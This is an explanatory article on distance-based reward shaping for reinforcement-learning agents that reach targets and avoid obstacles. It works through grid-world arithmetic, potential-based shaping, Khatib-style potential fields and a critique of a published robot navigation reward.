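# Distance-based reward shaping for reaching targets and avoiding obstacles in reinforcement learning, and how it goes wrong

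## What is reward shaping, and why use distances for it?

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The goal is often easy to recognise but hard to reach by luck, such as a robot arriving at its charging station or a gripper setting a cup on a shelf. Shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. When the goal is a place, distance is an obvious basis for these rewards. The designer rewards the program for getting nearer to the target and may penalise it for getting too near to an obstacle. This often works, but it can also teach the program unwanted behaviour or leave it stuck at a wall.

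### The basic concepts, on a small grid

A grid of 25 cells can show both how distance-based reward shaping works and how it goes wrong. The learning program, or agent, starts at S, in cell (1,3). The target T is at (5,3), and a wall fills cells (3,2), (3,3) and (3,4).

```
y=5   .  .  .  .  .
y=4   .  .  #  .  .
y=3   S  .  #  .  T
y=2   .  .  #  .  .
y=1   .  .  .  .  .
  x=  1  2  3  4  5
```

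The agent moves one cell up, down, left or right. If it tries to move into the wall or off the edge, it stays where it is. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one attempt). Every other move gives 0. This is the *true reward*, which measures what the designer wants. A *shaping reward* is any reward the designer adds to this to guide the agent.

A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. On the grid, that is just the agent's cell. For a robot arm, it would include joint angles, speeds and the positions of objects. An *action* is a choice available to the agent in a state, here one of the four moves. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each state.

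The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule of thumb that an agent effectively looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Discounting also makes the agent favor shorter routes, even though the true reward on the grid doesn't depend on time. With γ = 0.9, a route of eight moves has a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.478, and a route of ten moves has a return of about 0.387.

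A *value function* gives the average return an agent can expect from each state when it follows a particular policy. An *optimal policy* has the highest possible value in every state. More than one policy can be optimal. For example, eighteen routes around the wall take the minimum of eight moves, nine passing below it and nine above.

One advantage of this set-up is that the designer doesn't need to know how to do the task. Roy points out that being able to rate the result is enough. But a rating given only at the end gives the agent very little to learn from.

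### Why a sparse reward is hard to learn from

A learning algorithm improves a policy by comparing returns. It makes an action more likely if the action led to a higher return than expected. A *sparse reward* arrives only at rare events, such as reaching the target. Until the agent first reaches the target, every attempt returns 0, so comparing returns doesn't show which actions are better.

The agent has to reach the target by chance the first time. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences of eight moves, and 18 of them end at the target, so an agent moving at random finds a shortest route about once in 3,600 attempts. With more moves per attempt, it will also reach the target by longer routes, and on a grid this small a computer can run enough attempts for that to happen. But each additional move multiplies the number of sequences by four, and a real robot cannot make millions of attempts overnight.

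Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, measure sparsity by reward density, the share of all possible transitions (a state, an action and the state that follows) whose reward is above the base amount. On the wall grid, the reward density is 3/84, or about 0.036, because the agent can take four actions in each of 21 cells and three of those 84 moves enter the target.

Molinghen and Lenaerts also showed that reward density is a poor guide to difficulty. In a maze where 3 of 101 transitions gave a reward, they disabled up to four of the unrewarded ones. This raised the density, but an agent moving at random reached the exit less often. In another experiment, several agents had to get past two lasers before they could leave a grid, and crossing a laser earned no reward. Rewarding the agents for the first crossing of each laser helped them learn a good policy much faster.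 Delaying this reward by one to four steps left the density unchanged, but the longer the delay, the worse the resulting policies.

So it matters a good deal that the reward comes soon after the step it should reinforce. On the wall grid, that step is getting through the gap at (3,1) or (3,5), and the agent gets no true reward for it until at least four moves later.

A *dense reward* gives information at nearly every step. How much difference this makes depends on the task. In *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a simulated robot arm trained for up to a million steps on each of a set of manipulation tasks, and a task counted as solved once the arm succeeded ten times in a row. The sparse reward was enough for some tasks, such as closing a window. Most tasks needed a dense or shaped reward, and the arm did not solve the assembly task with any reward in the comparison. Many recent robotics projects still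 use only sparse rewards, according to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026).

### From animal training to distance

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then only for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. Trainers had worked this way for centuries before the psychologist B. F. Skinner formally described the method. Behavioranalysishistory's *Shaping*, an online history, dates his first deliberate shaping of a pigeon to 1943.

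Robot researchers took up the idea in the 1990s. Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), in *Robot shaping*, used reinforcement learning to shape the behaviour of simulated and real robots. Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky (1997), in *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, modelled the trainer's method and used it to teach a mobile robot several tasks built from the same innate behaviours.

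An animal trainer watches the animal and raises the standard as it improves. The Brown slides question whether anyone could, or would want to, keep adjusting rewards this way for an algorithm. Designers usually use a formula instead, fixed in advance, that scores every step automatically. Distance is convenient for this because a program can compute it from two sets of coordinates in any state, including states the designer never thought of, and because it changes as soon as the agent moves.

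On a grid, the usual choice is the Manhattan distance, the number of columns plus the number of rows between two cells. In open space, it is the Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line. Both are *straight-line distances* in the sense that they ignore whatever stands in between. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives a typical example. Simulated people in a grid world receive a true reward only at their goal cell, and a shaping reward based on Manhattan distance speeds up their training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) defines a dense reward for a simulated kitchen robot as the negative sum of two distances, gripper to handle and object to target position. That reward relies on positions the robot does not observe, which the simulator provides but which somebody would have to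 measure outside simulation.

The alternative is the *shortest-path distance*, the length of the shortest route around the obstacles. It is a better hint, but computing it requires a map and a route planner, and a designer who has both hardly needs a learner. A textbook chapter from the University of Queensland makes this point about hints in general, noting that a simple greedy search would be enough if the hint were perfect.

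On the wall grid, the Manhattan distance from start to target is 4, but the shortest routes take 8 moves. The table lists the cells along one of these routes. Its last column gives each cell's value under an optimal policy with γ = 0.9.

| Moves made | Cell | Manhattan distance | Moves still needed | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,3) | 4 | 8 | 0.478 |
| 1 | (2,3) | 3 | 7 | 0.531 |
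| 2 | (2,2) | 4 | 6 | 0.590 |
| 3 | (2,1) | 5 | 5 | 0.656 |
| 4 | (3,1) | 4 | 4 | 0.729 |
| 5 | (4,1) | 3 | 3 | 0.810 |
| 6 | (5,1) | 2 | 2 | 0.900 |
| 7 | (5,2) | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 8 | (5,3) | 0 | 0 | episode over |

The value climbs with every move, while the distance falls to 3, rises to 5 and then falls to 0. No route avoids this rise, because every way past the wall goes through (2,1) or (2,5), and both cells are farther from the target than the start is. The Manhattan distance is still a fairly good guide over the whole grid, because in 15 of the 21 cells it equals the number of moves still needed. The other six cells are directly behind the wall, and the agent starts in one of them.

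### A changed optimum and stalled learning

Suppose the designer gives the agent a reward of 0.5 for every move that lowers the Manhattan distance to the target, and no penalty for moves that raise it. An agent at (5,2), one step from the target, can step in and receive 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which ends the episode. It can also step back to (5,1), return to (5,2), and repeat this forever. Each return gives it another 0.5, and with γ = 0.9 the discounted total is 0.5 × 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.37. This is more than 1.5, so the shaping reward has changed which behaviour is best, and the agent now does better by never reaching the target.

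The best-known case of this fault is a simulated bicycle that, in 1998, learned to ride in circles. The fault is still a concern. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, warns that bonuses repeated at every step can reward longer episodes or a delayed finish.

Suppose the designer also subtracts 0.5 for every move that raises the distance. Hovering beside the target no longer builds up reward, and an eight-move route is again the best behaviour from the start, returning about 1.62, against 0.5 for walking to (2,3) and staying there. But the agent learns early that stepping to (2,3) earns reward. From there, moving right bumps into the wall and earns nothing, and each of the other three moves loses 0.5. To get round the wall, the agent has to take two penalties in a row, and it needs six moves of the route before its total reward passes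 that of an agent that stayed at (2,3). Standing at the wall is a *local optimum*: no small change improves it, although a quite different behaviour is better. An agent that rarely tries long detours may never find the route, so the shaping reward can keep it from learning the behaviour the designer wanted, even though that behaviour is the best one.

The two failures can look alike, since in both cases the agent never reaches the target, but they need different remedies. More exploration, longer training or a stronger algorithm may get a stalled agent round the wall. Where the optimum itself has changed, these measures only reinforce the wrong behaviour, and the designer has to change the reward. Roy notes that a reward function should both let the agent learn efficiently and lead it to the behaviour its designers intended, and that these two aims often conflict.

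*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that a certain family of shaping rewards can never change which policies are optimal. Rewarding the agent for moving closer to the target and penalizing it equally for moving away belongs to this family, given a small correction for discounting. The theorem does not guarantee faster learning, and according to the University of Queensland chapter, such shaping can lengthen learning as well as shorten it.

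### Two meanings of "potential"

That family is called potential-based shaping. The word "potential" can be confusing here because robotics has an older use of it that also involves targets and obstacles.

In reward shaping, a *potential* Φ is a number that the designer assigns to each state, with higher numbers for states that seem better. The agent gains shaping reward when it moves to a state with higher Φ and loses some when it moves to one with lower Φ. A natural choice for Φ is minus the distance to the target. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, trace the term "potential" to physics, where the energy needed to move an object through certain force fields depends only on the start and end points. Similarly, the total reward an agent collects from this kind of shaping depends only on its first and last states.

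An *artificial potential field* U is a function that assigns each position a value, low at the target and high near obstacles. It comes from robot control and involves no learning. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, treated the target as an "attractive pole" and the obstacles as "repulsive surfaces", and had the controller continually push the robot down the slope of U. The method was fast enough to steer a robot arm around moving obstacles. Khatib also noted that in a cluttered space, U can have low points away from the target where the robot may get stuck. Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, give the inside of a U-shaped obstacle as an example of such a trap. They abandoned the method because of this and other problems after experiments with a real mobile robot.

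A designer can turn a field U into a shaping potential by setting Φ = −U, but a learning agent can behave differently from a robot that follows U directly. Suppose U is the Manhattan distance on the wall grid. A robot that always moves down the slope of U gets stuck at (2,3), because every open neighbouring cell has a higher value. A learning agent with Φ = −U receives the same slope as small rewards and penalties, but it is trained to maximise the return over the whole route, and the route around the wall has the higher return. The agent can learn to leave (2,3) if it explores enough to discover this.

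## How does a distance to a target become a reward?

Once a designer has a distance, they must still decide what to reward. The reward can depend on where the agent is or on how far it has just moved toward the target, with or without a penalty for moving away. On the wall grid, these three choices give the same eight-move walk total rewards of −22, 4 and 6, respectively.

Distance terms are usually added to a simpler reward. *Role of reward shaping in object-goal navigation* (2022) reports that in most visual navigation work at the time, the agent received a large reward on arrival and a small penalty at every other step. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of robots that move among people, found arrival rewards and collision penalties in all the work it covered. Some of that work added a reward for each step towards the goal.

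### The common forms

In the table, d is the distance to the target before a move, d′ is the distance after it, m is the smallest distance the agent had reached earlier in the episode, and θ is the angle between the agent's heading and the direction of the target. The designer chooses the positive constants k, B and c. The last column concerns an agent that stays close to the target without entering the zone that counts as arrival.

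| Form | Reward for a step | Advancing | Standing still | Retreating | Hovering just outside the success radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative distance | −d′ | Shrinking penalty | Constant penalty | Growing penalty | Small penalty every step |
| Signed progress | d − d′ | Gain | 0 | Equal loss | 0 overall |
| One-sided progress | max(0, d − d′) | Gain | 0 | 0 | Gain on every inward move |
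| Progress past the best distance | max(0, m − d′) | Gain if it sets a record | 0 | 0 | 0 after the first approach |
| Saturating penalty | −(1 − e^(−d′/k)) | Shrinking penalty, fastest near the target | Constant penalty | Growing penalty, never above 1 | Small penalty every step |
| Saturating bonus | e^(−d′/k) | Growing bonus | Constant bonus | Shrinking bonus | Nearly the full bonus every step |
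| Heading alignment | cos θ | Bonus if facing the target | Bonus if facing the target | Penalty if turned away, bonus if reversing | Full bonus every step if facing the target |
| Arrival bonus | B on arrival, otherwise 0 | 0 until arrival | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step cost | −c | −c | −c | −c | −c |

Negative distance works like rent. The agent pays at every step until the episode ends, and it pays less the closer it lives to the target, so it does best by arriving soon. (Any other way of ending the episode also stops the rent, including a crash.)

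Signed progress instead rewards movement toward the target and penalizes movement away from it. Apart from the correction for discounting, it is potential-based shaping with Φ = −d, so its total over an episode is the starting distance minus the final distance.

One-sided progress drops the penalty for retreating. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, used it for a simulated robot arm that had to reach past two pillars, because a detour around a pillar may first lead away from the target. It also allows the loop described earlier, in which the agent backs away and earns the same reward again. Hao's other reward terms happen to prevent this. The arm moves at most 0.05 m per step, so a swing out and back earns at most 0.05, while the step cost for the two steps is 0.10. The progress term also made little difference. With it, 94.3% of attempts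 reached the target without a collision, compared with 93.7% without it, averaged over 30 training runs each. Hao's reward also contains −d′, which already makes nearer positions better than farther ones.

Another way to stop an agent from earning the same reward repeatedly is to reward it only when it gets closer to the target than it has been before. Liang, Ardalan and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, did this for a four-legged robot that pursues a series of goals, resetting the record distance at each goal. They acknowledge that the robot may still walk into a dead end to collect rewards there, and they add a time penalty to discourage it. Luo and Cai (2025), in *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation*, point out that the same move from the same place can now earn different rewards depending on what happened earlier. Standard algorithms assume that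 the state determines the reward, so Luo and Cai made the record part of the state.

### Three totals for one route

The route listed earlier for the wall grid passes through Manhattan distances 4, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Without discounting, and leaving out the true reward, the first three forms add up as follows:

- Negative distance: −(3 + 4 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0) = −22
- Signed progress: 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4
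- One-sided progress: 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6

A single total means little without others to compare it with, so the next table adds three more ways to use eight moves.

| Eight moves | Negative distance | Signed progress | One-sided progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listed route, along the wall | −22 | 4 | 6 |
| A route through the corner (1,1) | −26 | 4 | 6 |
| One step to (2,3), then seven moves into the wall | −24 | 1 | 1 |
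| Back and forth between (1,3) and (2,3) | −28 | 0 | 4 |

The first two rows are both shortest routes, with the same true return. Negative distance still gives the route along the wall 4 points more, because its early moves are in cells that look closer to the target. Over these eight moves, even standing at the wall scores higher than the route through the corner. Standing there becomes the worse choice only because the agent keeps losing 3 points a move after the others have finished.

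Signed progress gives 4 to every route that ends at the target, whatever its length, while one-sided progress favours longer routes. Each unblocked move on this grid changes the distance by exactly one, so a ten-move route to the target with no blocked moves has seven approaches and three retreats, and one-sided progress gives it 7. Neither reward favours shorter routes, so discounting or a step cost has to do that. Rewarding the agent only for getting closer than it has been before would give 4 for the listed route: 1 for the first move, nothing for the next four, and 3 in total for the last three.

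### Saturating, heading and arrival terms

With −d′, the penalty doubles when the distance to the target doubles, and in a large room it can outweigh all the other reward terms. A saturating form such as 1 − e^(−d/k) levels off as the distance grows. With k = 5 m, it changes by 0.18 over the last metre before the target but by only 0.02 between 11 m and 10 m.

The saturating penalty and the saturating bonus differ only by the constant 1, so they rank positions in the same order. However, each extra step lowers the total reward under the penalty and raises it under the bonus. If reaching the target ends the episode, an agent trained with the bonus gives up the reward it would have collected in later steps by reaching it.

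*PolicyIK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this conflict by ending episodes only at the time limit. The robot arm must bring its hand within 1 mm and 0.2° of a target pose and hold it there. It receives saturating bonuses of the form 1 − tanh(d/σ), plus a fixed "dwell" reward for every step within tolerance. Among simulated tasks where the arm reached tolerance, it failed to hold the pose through the final second in 2.4% with the dwell reward and 7.8% without it.

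The saturating terms in the same project give the arm almost no extra reward for closing the last millimetre. Even the narrower of the main bonuses, with σ = 5 cm, changes by at most 2% of its range over that distance. Liu and colleagues therefore added a group of progress terms, including a reward for new records, a potential-based term and a penalty for slipping back from the best accuracy so far. Removing the group lowered success modestly, from 93.5% to 91.7% averaged over three training runs, with the dwell reward and the broad bonuses still in place.

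A heading term can guide a robot that has to turn before it can approach the target. In its plain form, cos θ, it also rewards a robot that faces the target and never moves. *SEA-Nav* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot, multiplies cos θ by forward speed, so this term gives no reward at a standstill. *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance* (2026) instead adds a multiple of cos σ − 1 to a negative-distance reward for a robot arm, where σ is the angle between the hand's movement and a reference direction that bends away from obstacles. The added term is at most 0, so good alignment avoids a penalty without adding positive reward.

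In 100 simulated tests per condition, this term raised the share of collision-free arrivals from 62% to 75% when the arm had distance readings only at its hand, and from 56% to 78% when it had readings along its length. On the real arm, with ten trials per condition, the share fell from 60% to 40% with readings only at the hand and stayed at 70% with readings along the arm. Ten trials are too few to show that the term did harm, but nothing in them suggests that the simulated gain carried over.

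For arriving to be the better choice, the arrival bonus must exceed the discounted return from hovering near the target forever. If hovering gives a net reward of h per step, that return is h/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With h = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bonus must exceed 100. If h is zero or negative, any positive bonus is enough.

### Taking apart the LCLA reward

In *LCLA*, Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026) built a wheeled robot that drives to an object named in an instruction, such as "Navigate to the chair". They first trained an expert in simulation that received exact positions instead of camera images, and then trained a second network to operate the expert's controls using images and language. The expert's reward has seven terms, several of which appear in the catalogue above.

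To compare the terms, suppose the robot starts 6 m from the target and drives straight at it at 0.6 m/s, with no obstacles nearby. The control step is 1/30 s, so the robot covers 0.02 m per step. Success requires a distance below 1.5 m and a heading error below 30°, and the robot meets both conditions after 225 steps. The last column adds up each term without discounting.

| Term | Reward for a step | Total for the drive |
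|---|---|---|
| Progress | 15(d − d′) | 67.5 |
| "Potential" | −10(1 − e^(−d′/5)) | about −1,151 |
| Heading | 5(e^(cos θ) − 1) | about 1,933 |
| Forward motion | 0.5 × speed × max(0, cos θ) | 67.5 |
| Obstacle | Penalty when an obstacle is nearer than 0.5 m | 0 |
| Boundary | −10 outside the room | 0 |
| Success | 200, once | 200 |

The progress term is signed and has a weight of 15, but it contributes less to the reward than that weight suggests. The robot earns 15 points for each metre it moves closer to the target, whereas it can earn the heading bonus, up to 8.6 points, thirty times a second.

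Subedi and colleagues list this term under "progress and potential-based shaping", but it is a saturating penalty applied at every step. A potential-based term would use the same expression as Φ and give the robot γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at each step. Ignoring the discount, these rewards would add up to −2.6 − (−7.0) = 4.4 over this drive, whatever the route. The printed term instead subtracts about 1,151 points, and more if the robot drives slowly. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell covers only the difference, so it does not guarantee that this term leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

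The heading term ranges from about −3.2 when the agent faces away from the target to 8.6 when it faces the target, whether or not the agent is moving. The forward-motion term depends on speed, but it adds only 0.3 per step at 0.6 m/s.

The obstacle penalty starts when the robot is within 0.5 m of an obstacle and grows as it gets closer, up to a nominal maximum of 3. The formula ignores obstacles within 1.5 m of the goal and obstacles within 0.3 m of the robot. Because of the second exception, the penalty can never exceed 1.2, and it disappears once the robot is within 0.3 m of the obstacle. A collision ends the episode but adds no separate penalty.

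On its own, the "potential" penalty would encourage the robot to finish quickly. The heading bonus reverses that incentive because it exceeds the penalty whenever the target is less than 9.8 m away, which covers most of a room measuring about 10.8 by 7.1 m. A robot that faces its target within that distance therefore keeps earning positive net reward until it arrives.

A stationary robot facing the target from 1.6 m away, just outside the success radius, receives 8.6 − 2.7 = 5.9 points per step. In 35 steps, a little over a second, that adds up to more than the success bonus. Over a full 15-second episode, driving to 1.6 m and stopping there earns about 2,230 points, while completing the task earns about 1,120. With discounting, stopping there still earns more for any γ above roughly 0.97.

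Yet the trained expert did not hover. It succeeded in 97.7% of its test episodes and collided in the other 2.3%, so none ran out of time. A plausible explanation is that a robot learning to face the target and drive forward crosses the 1.5 m line long before it could learn to stop short of it, and each crossing earns 200 points at once. The discount factor may also have been low enough to favour arrival. Either way, the result shows only how this training run turned out, and the formula still rewards hovering just as much. Changing the heading term to 5(e^(cos θ) − e) would remove the problem, because perfect alignment would then earn 0 and hovering would lose 2.7 points per step.

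### Why the printed weights can mislead

The LCLA totals depend heavily on the length of a control step. If the same robot made decisions 60 times a second, the drive would take 450 steps. With the same weights, the heading total would double to about 3,866 and the "potential" total to about −2,302, while progress would stay at 67.5 and the success bonus at 200. Changing units has a similar effect, since measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies a progress term by 100 and leaves a heading term as it was.

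Some software, such as the robot-learning library mjlab, corrects for step length automatically. Its documentation page *Rewards* explains that the library by default multiplies every term by the duration of a step, so that a task has the same expected total at 50 steps a second as at 200. This works for terms that depend on the current state, such as −d′ or cos θ. But a progress term already shrinks with the step, so the multiplication shrinks it again. The progress reward for the same journey and the one-time arrival bonus are then both a quarter as large at 200 steps a second as at 50. Liu and colleagues also multiply all their terms by 1/30 s, which is harmless as long as the control rate stays fixed.

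Designers often set a weight by deciding how much reward a typical step should earn. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) uses a progress weight of 50 for a small two-legged robot in a maze, so that an advance of 0.01 earns 0.5, which is large enough to matter alongside the penalties. Touching a wall also brings a penalty of 0.5, so if the robot advances by 0.01 while scraping along a wall, the progress reward and the wall penalty cancel on that step.

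Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant does not change the best policy. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change it if the agent can make the episode longer or shorter. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) describes a mobile robot whose reward terms each range from −1 to 1. Its designers chose this range instead of −1 to 0 to discourage the robot from learning to crash immediately. The LCLA arithmetic shows the opposite risk, that positive reward at each step can make continuing the episode more rewarding than finishing it.

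Learning algorithms also do some rescaling. Most of the projects in this section use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a policy according to each action's *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. Common PPO software rescales the advantages in each batch of experience to a standard spread. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) warns that doing this separately for each reward term would erase the terms' relative sizes, and therefore the designer's weights, so it divides all the terms by one common factor.

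A reward term can add up to a large total without having much influence, because advantages compare actions. If the robot faces the target whichever of two actions it takes, it gets the same heading bonus for both, so the bonus doesn't affect the comparison unless one action ends the episode sooner.

Clipping, which replaces values beyond a limit with the limit itself, changes the balance only in part of the range. Liu and colleagues cap their potential at 50 times the tolerance, or 50 mm and 10°. Farther out, moving closer doesn't raise the potential, so the broader distance terms have to guide the arm. They also cap the penalty for slipping back at three times the tolerance, so that a large detour incurs the same penalty as a small one.

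Clipping can also help the learner. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) capped the velocity-error term and left the main reward unchanged. For a two-link pendulum and a robot arm, this reduced both extreme returns and the errors of the critic, the network that estimates future return. The arm's controller failed without the cap and succeeded with it, but these diagnostic runs used a single random seed.

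## How does an obstacle become a penalty?

With obstacles, the reward can use a second distance, the *clearance* between the agent and the nearest obstacle surface. The simplest obstacle term ignores clearance and penalises the agent only for hitting something. Other terms penalise the agent once clearance falls below a distance the designer chooses, and many of them are based on Khatib's artificial potential field.

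### Khatib's field, with numbers

The field U has an attractive part, which depends on the distance d to the target, and a repulsive part, which depends on the clearance ρ. Ikeshima and colleagues, who built the robot arm with the heading reward that bends away from obstacles, give the two parts in this form:

- Attractive: ½k·d²
- Repulsive: ½η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)² when ρ is at most ρ₀, and 0 beyond that

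The constants k and η set the strength of each part, and an obstacle has an effect only within the distance ρ₀. The slope of U gives a force of k·d toward the target and a force of η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)/ρ² away from the obstacle. Khatib wanted the repulsive part to grow without limit at the obstacle's surface, so that it would act as a barrier, and to vanish farther out, so that distant obstacles would not disturb the motion. He chose ρ₀ based on the robot's speed and how well it can brake.

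Suppose a robot drives straight at a long wall, and its target is 1.5 m beyond the wall's near face. With k = 1, η = 0.1 and ρ₀ = 1 m, the forces on the robot change as follows.

| Clearance (m) | Distance to target (m) | Attraction | Repulsion | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 | 3.13 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 2.05 |
| 0.33 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.88 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 4.80 | 1.98 |

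The robot stops about 33 cm from the wall, where the two forces cancel. If something nudges it sideways, the attraction pulls it back to the point opposite the target. U is lower here than anywhere nearby, but much lower still at the target.

### Traps, doorways and oscillation

Khatib left escaping such traps to a separate planner, which would choose intermediate goals for the robot. Koren and Borenstein also resorted to a planner and described faults that appear even without a trap.

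When a robot approaches a doorway, a repulsive force from each door post pushes it back and to one side. The sideways parts of the two forces cancel, leaving a force directly away from the opening. If that force is stronger than the attraction to the target, the robot turns away.

Another problem is oscillation. Koren and Borenstein tested CARMEL, a 125 kg robot with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. To rule out sensor noise, they switched off its ultrasonic sensors and entered the obstacles into its map by hand. As the robot drove along a wall, it began to weave when it reached a break in the wall's line. It adjusted smoothly when a wide corridor suddenly narrowed, but a similar change in a narrow corridor made it oscillate until it collided. They used equations to trace the oscillation to delay. Repulsion changes steeply with clearance, and a fast or heavy robot has already moved on by the time it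 has measured the force and steered. They thought most other researchers had missed the problem because those researchers worked in simulation or with slow robots.

A learning agent can escape a trap by exploring, and if training includes realistic delays, it can learn to steer early enough to avoid the oscillation. The doorway problem can still occur in a different form, as a later example on the wall grid shows.

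### Targets close to an obstacle

The attraction k·d falls to zero as the robot reaches its target, but the repulsion may not. If the target is 0.5 m in front of the wall, on the robot's side, and the constants are the same, the repulsion at the target is 0.4, so the robot stops about 14 cm from the target.

Ge and Cui (2000) described this problem in *New potential functions for mobile robot path planning* and proposed making the repulsion also depend on the distance to the target. For example, multiplying the repulsive part by d² makes it zero at the target. Since neither part of U can be negative, the target is then the lowest point of the field. *Robust UAV Path Planning with Obstacle Avoidance for Emergency Rescue* (2025) also strengthens the attraction near the target. Traps elsewhere can remain after either fix, and weaker repulsion near the target gives the robot less protection there.

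This fault matters more for learning than a trap does. If a designer uses −U as the reward at every step and arrival does not end the episode, the agent does best by staying at the lowest point of U. In the example, that point is 14 cm from the target, and better exploration would only help the agent find it sooner.

### Navigation functions

Traps are avoidable if the designer knows enough about the space. Rimon and Koditschek (1988), in *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, considered a point-sized robot inside a large ball, with smaller balls as obstacles. They looked for what they called a *navigation function*, a smooth field with a single minimum, at the target, and the value 1 on every boundary. Their solution is

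U = d² / (d²ⁿ + β)^(1/n)

Here β is a product with one factor for each boundary. Each factor is zero on its own boundary and positive in the free space around it. At the target, d and U are both 0. On any boundary, β is 0, so the fraction equals 1.

Raising n removes the traps by pushing every flat point of U except the target toward the surface of an obstacle. The robot can still go downhill there by moving sideways around the ball, so the flat point is a saddle and not a trap. Rimon and Koditschek proved that a large enough n achieves this for any arrangement in which the balls do not touch.

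The guarantee covers almost all starting points. A robot heading for the exact centre of a ball-shaped obstacle has to go left or right, but with any smooth field there are some starting points from which the robot does neither and gets stuck at a saddle point. Filippidis and Kyriakopoulos note that the robot's balance there is unstable, so in practice a small disturbance is enough to free it.

*Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions* (1992), by the same two researchers, extended the construction to other shapes by stretching the space until each obstacle became a ball. It also showed that a navigation function exists for any robot and obstacle course. But constructing one, like computing shortest-path distances, requires complete knowledge of the free space.

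### Three obstacle terms for a learning agent

A learning agent needs only a numerical reward at each step, so the designer doesn't have to use Khatib's formula. *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a training system for quadrotor drones, describes three kinds of obstacle term. A *collision penalty* is a fixed amount applied on contact. A *proximity penalty* grows as the clearance shrinks. A *barrier-style term* also depends on how fast the agent is approaching the obstacle.

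The table gives an example of each. The collision penalty is 10. The proximity penalty is ((0.5 − ρ)/0.5)² within 0.5 m of the obstacle, where ρ is the clearance in metres. The barrier-style term is min(0, v + 2(ρ − 0.1)), where v is the rate at which the clearance changes, in metres per second, and is negative during an approach.

| Situation | Collision penalty | Proximity penalty | Barrier-style term |
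|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m from a wall, approaching at 3 m/s | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 0.2 m away, moving parallel to the wall | 0 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 0.2 m away, approaching at 1 m/s | 0 | −0.36 | −0.8 |
| Touching the wall at 1 m/s | −10 | −1 | −1.2 |

A collision penalty is constant everywhere outside the obstacle, so an agent that misses a wall by a millimetre receives the same reward from it as one that misses by a metre. If the reward function also penalises time or distance, the route closer to the wall is usually the better one. The agent also learns nothing about the wall until it hits it.

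Some designers leave the penalty out and end the episode on contact. *SkyDreamer* (2025), a drone-racing project, reports that penalties hindered learning and brought no benefit over ending the episode alone. Ending the episode deters the agent only if it would otherwise have collected positive reward, so this approach does not work with a plain negative-distance reward.

Ikeshima and colleagues instead double the agent's distance penalty while it is in collision. The extra penalty therefore shrinks as the agent nears the target, from 0.5 per step at half a metre to 0.02 at 2 cm.

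*RUMOR* (2024), a system for a mobile robot among moving obstacles, combines a collision penalty of 15 with a proximity penalty of 0.1 × (0.2 − ρ), which applies when the robot's distance ρ to an obstacle is less than 0.2 m. The proximity penalty is at most 0.02 per step, so the robot could spend 750 steps almost touching an obstacle before the total matched the penalty for one collision. A penalty this small mainly helps the robot choose between routes that are otherwise about equally good.

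A large penalty can stop the agent from using a gap at all. Suppose the agent on the wall grid receives a penalty p whenever it enters a cell that shares an edge with the wall. The best of the eighteen shortest routes are then the two through the corners (1,1) and (1,5), because they incur the penalty only once, in the gap at (3,1) or (3,5), where the agent cannot avoid it. The agent enters the gap on its fourth move, so with γ = 0.9 the penalty reduces its return by 0.729p, while reaching the target adds 0.478. If p is above 0.656, the best policy is to stay at the start, because the whole trip would have a negative return. The robot at the doorway, by contrast, turned back because of the forces on it at that moment.

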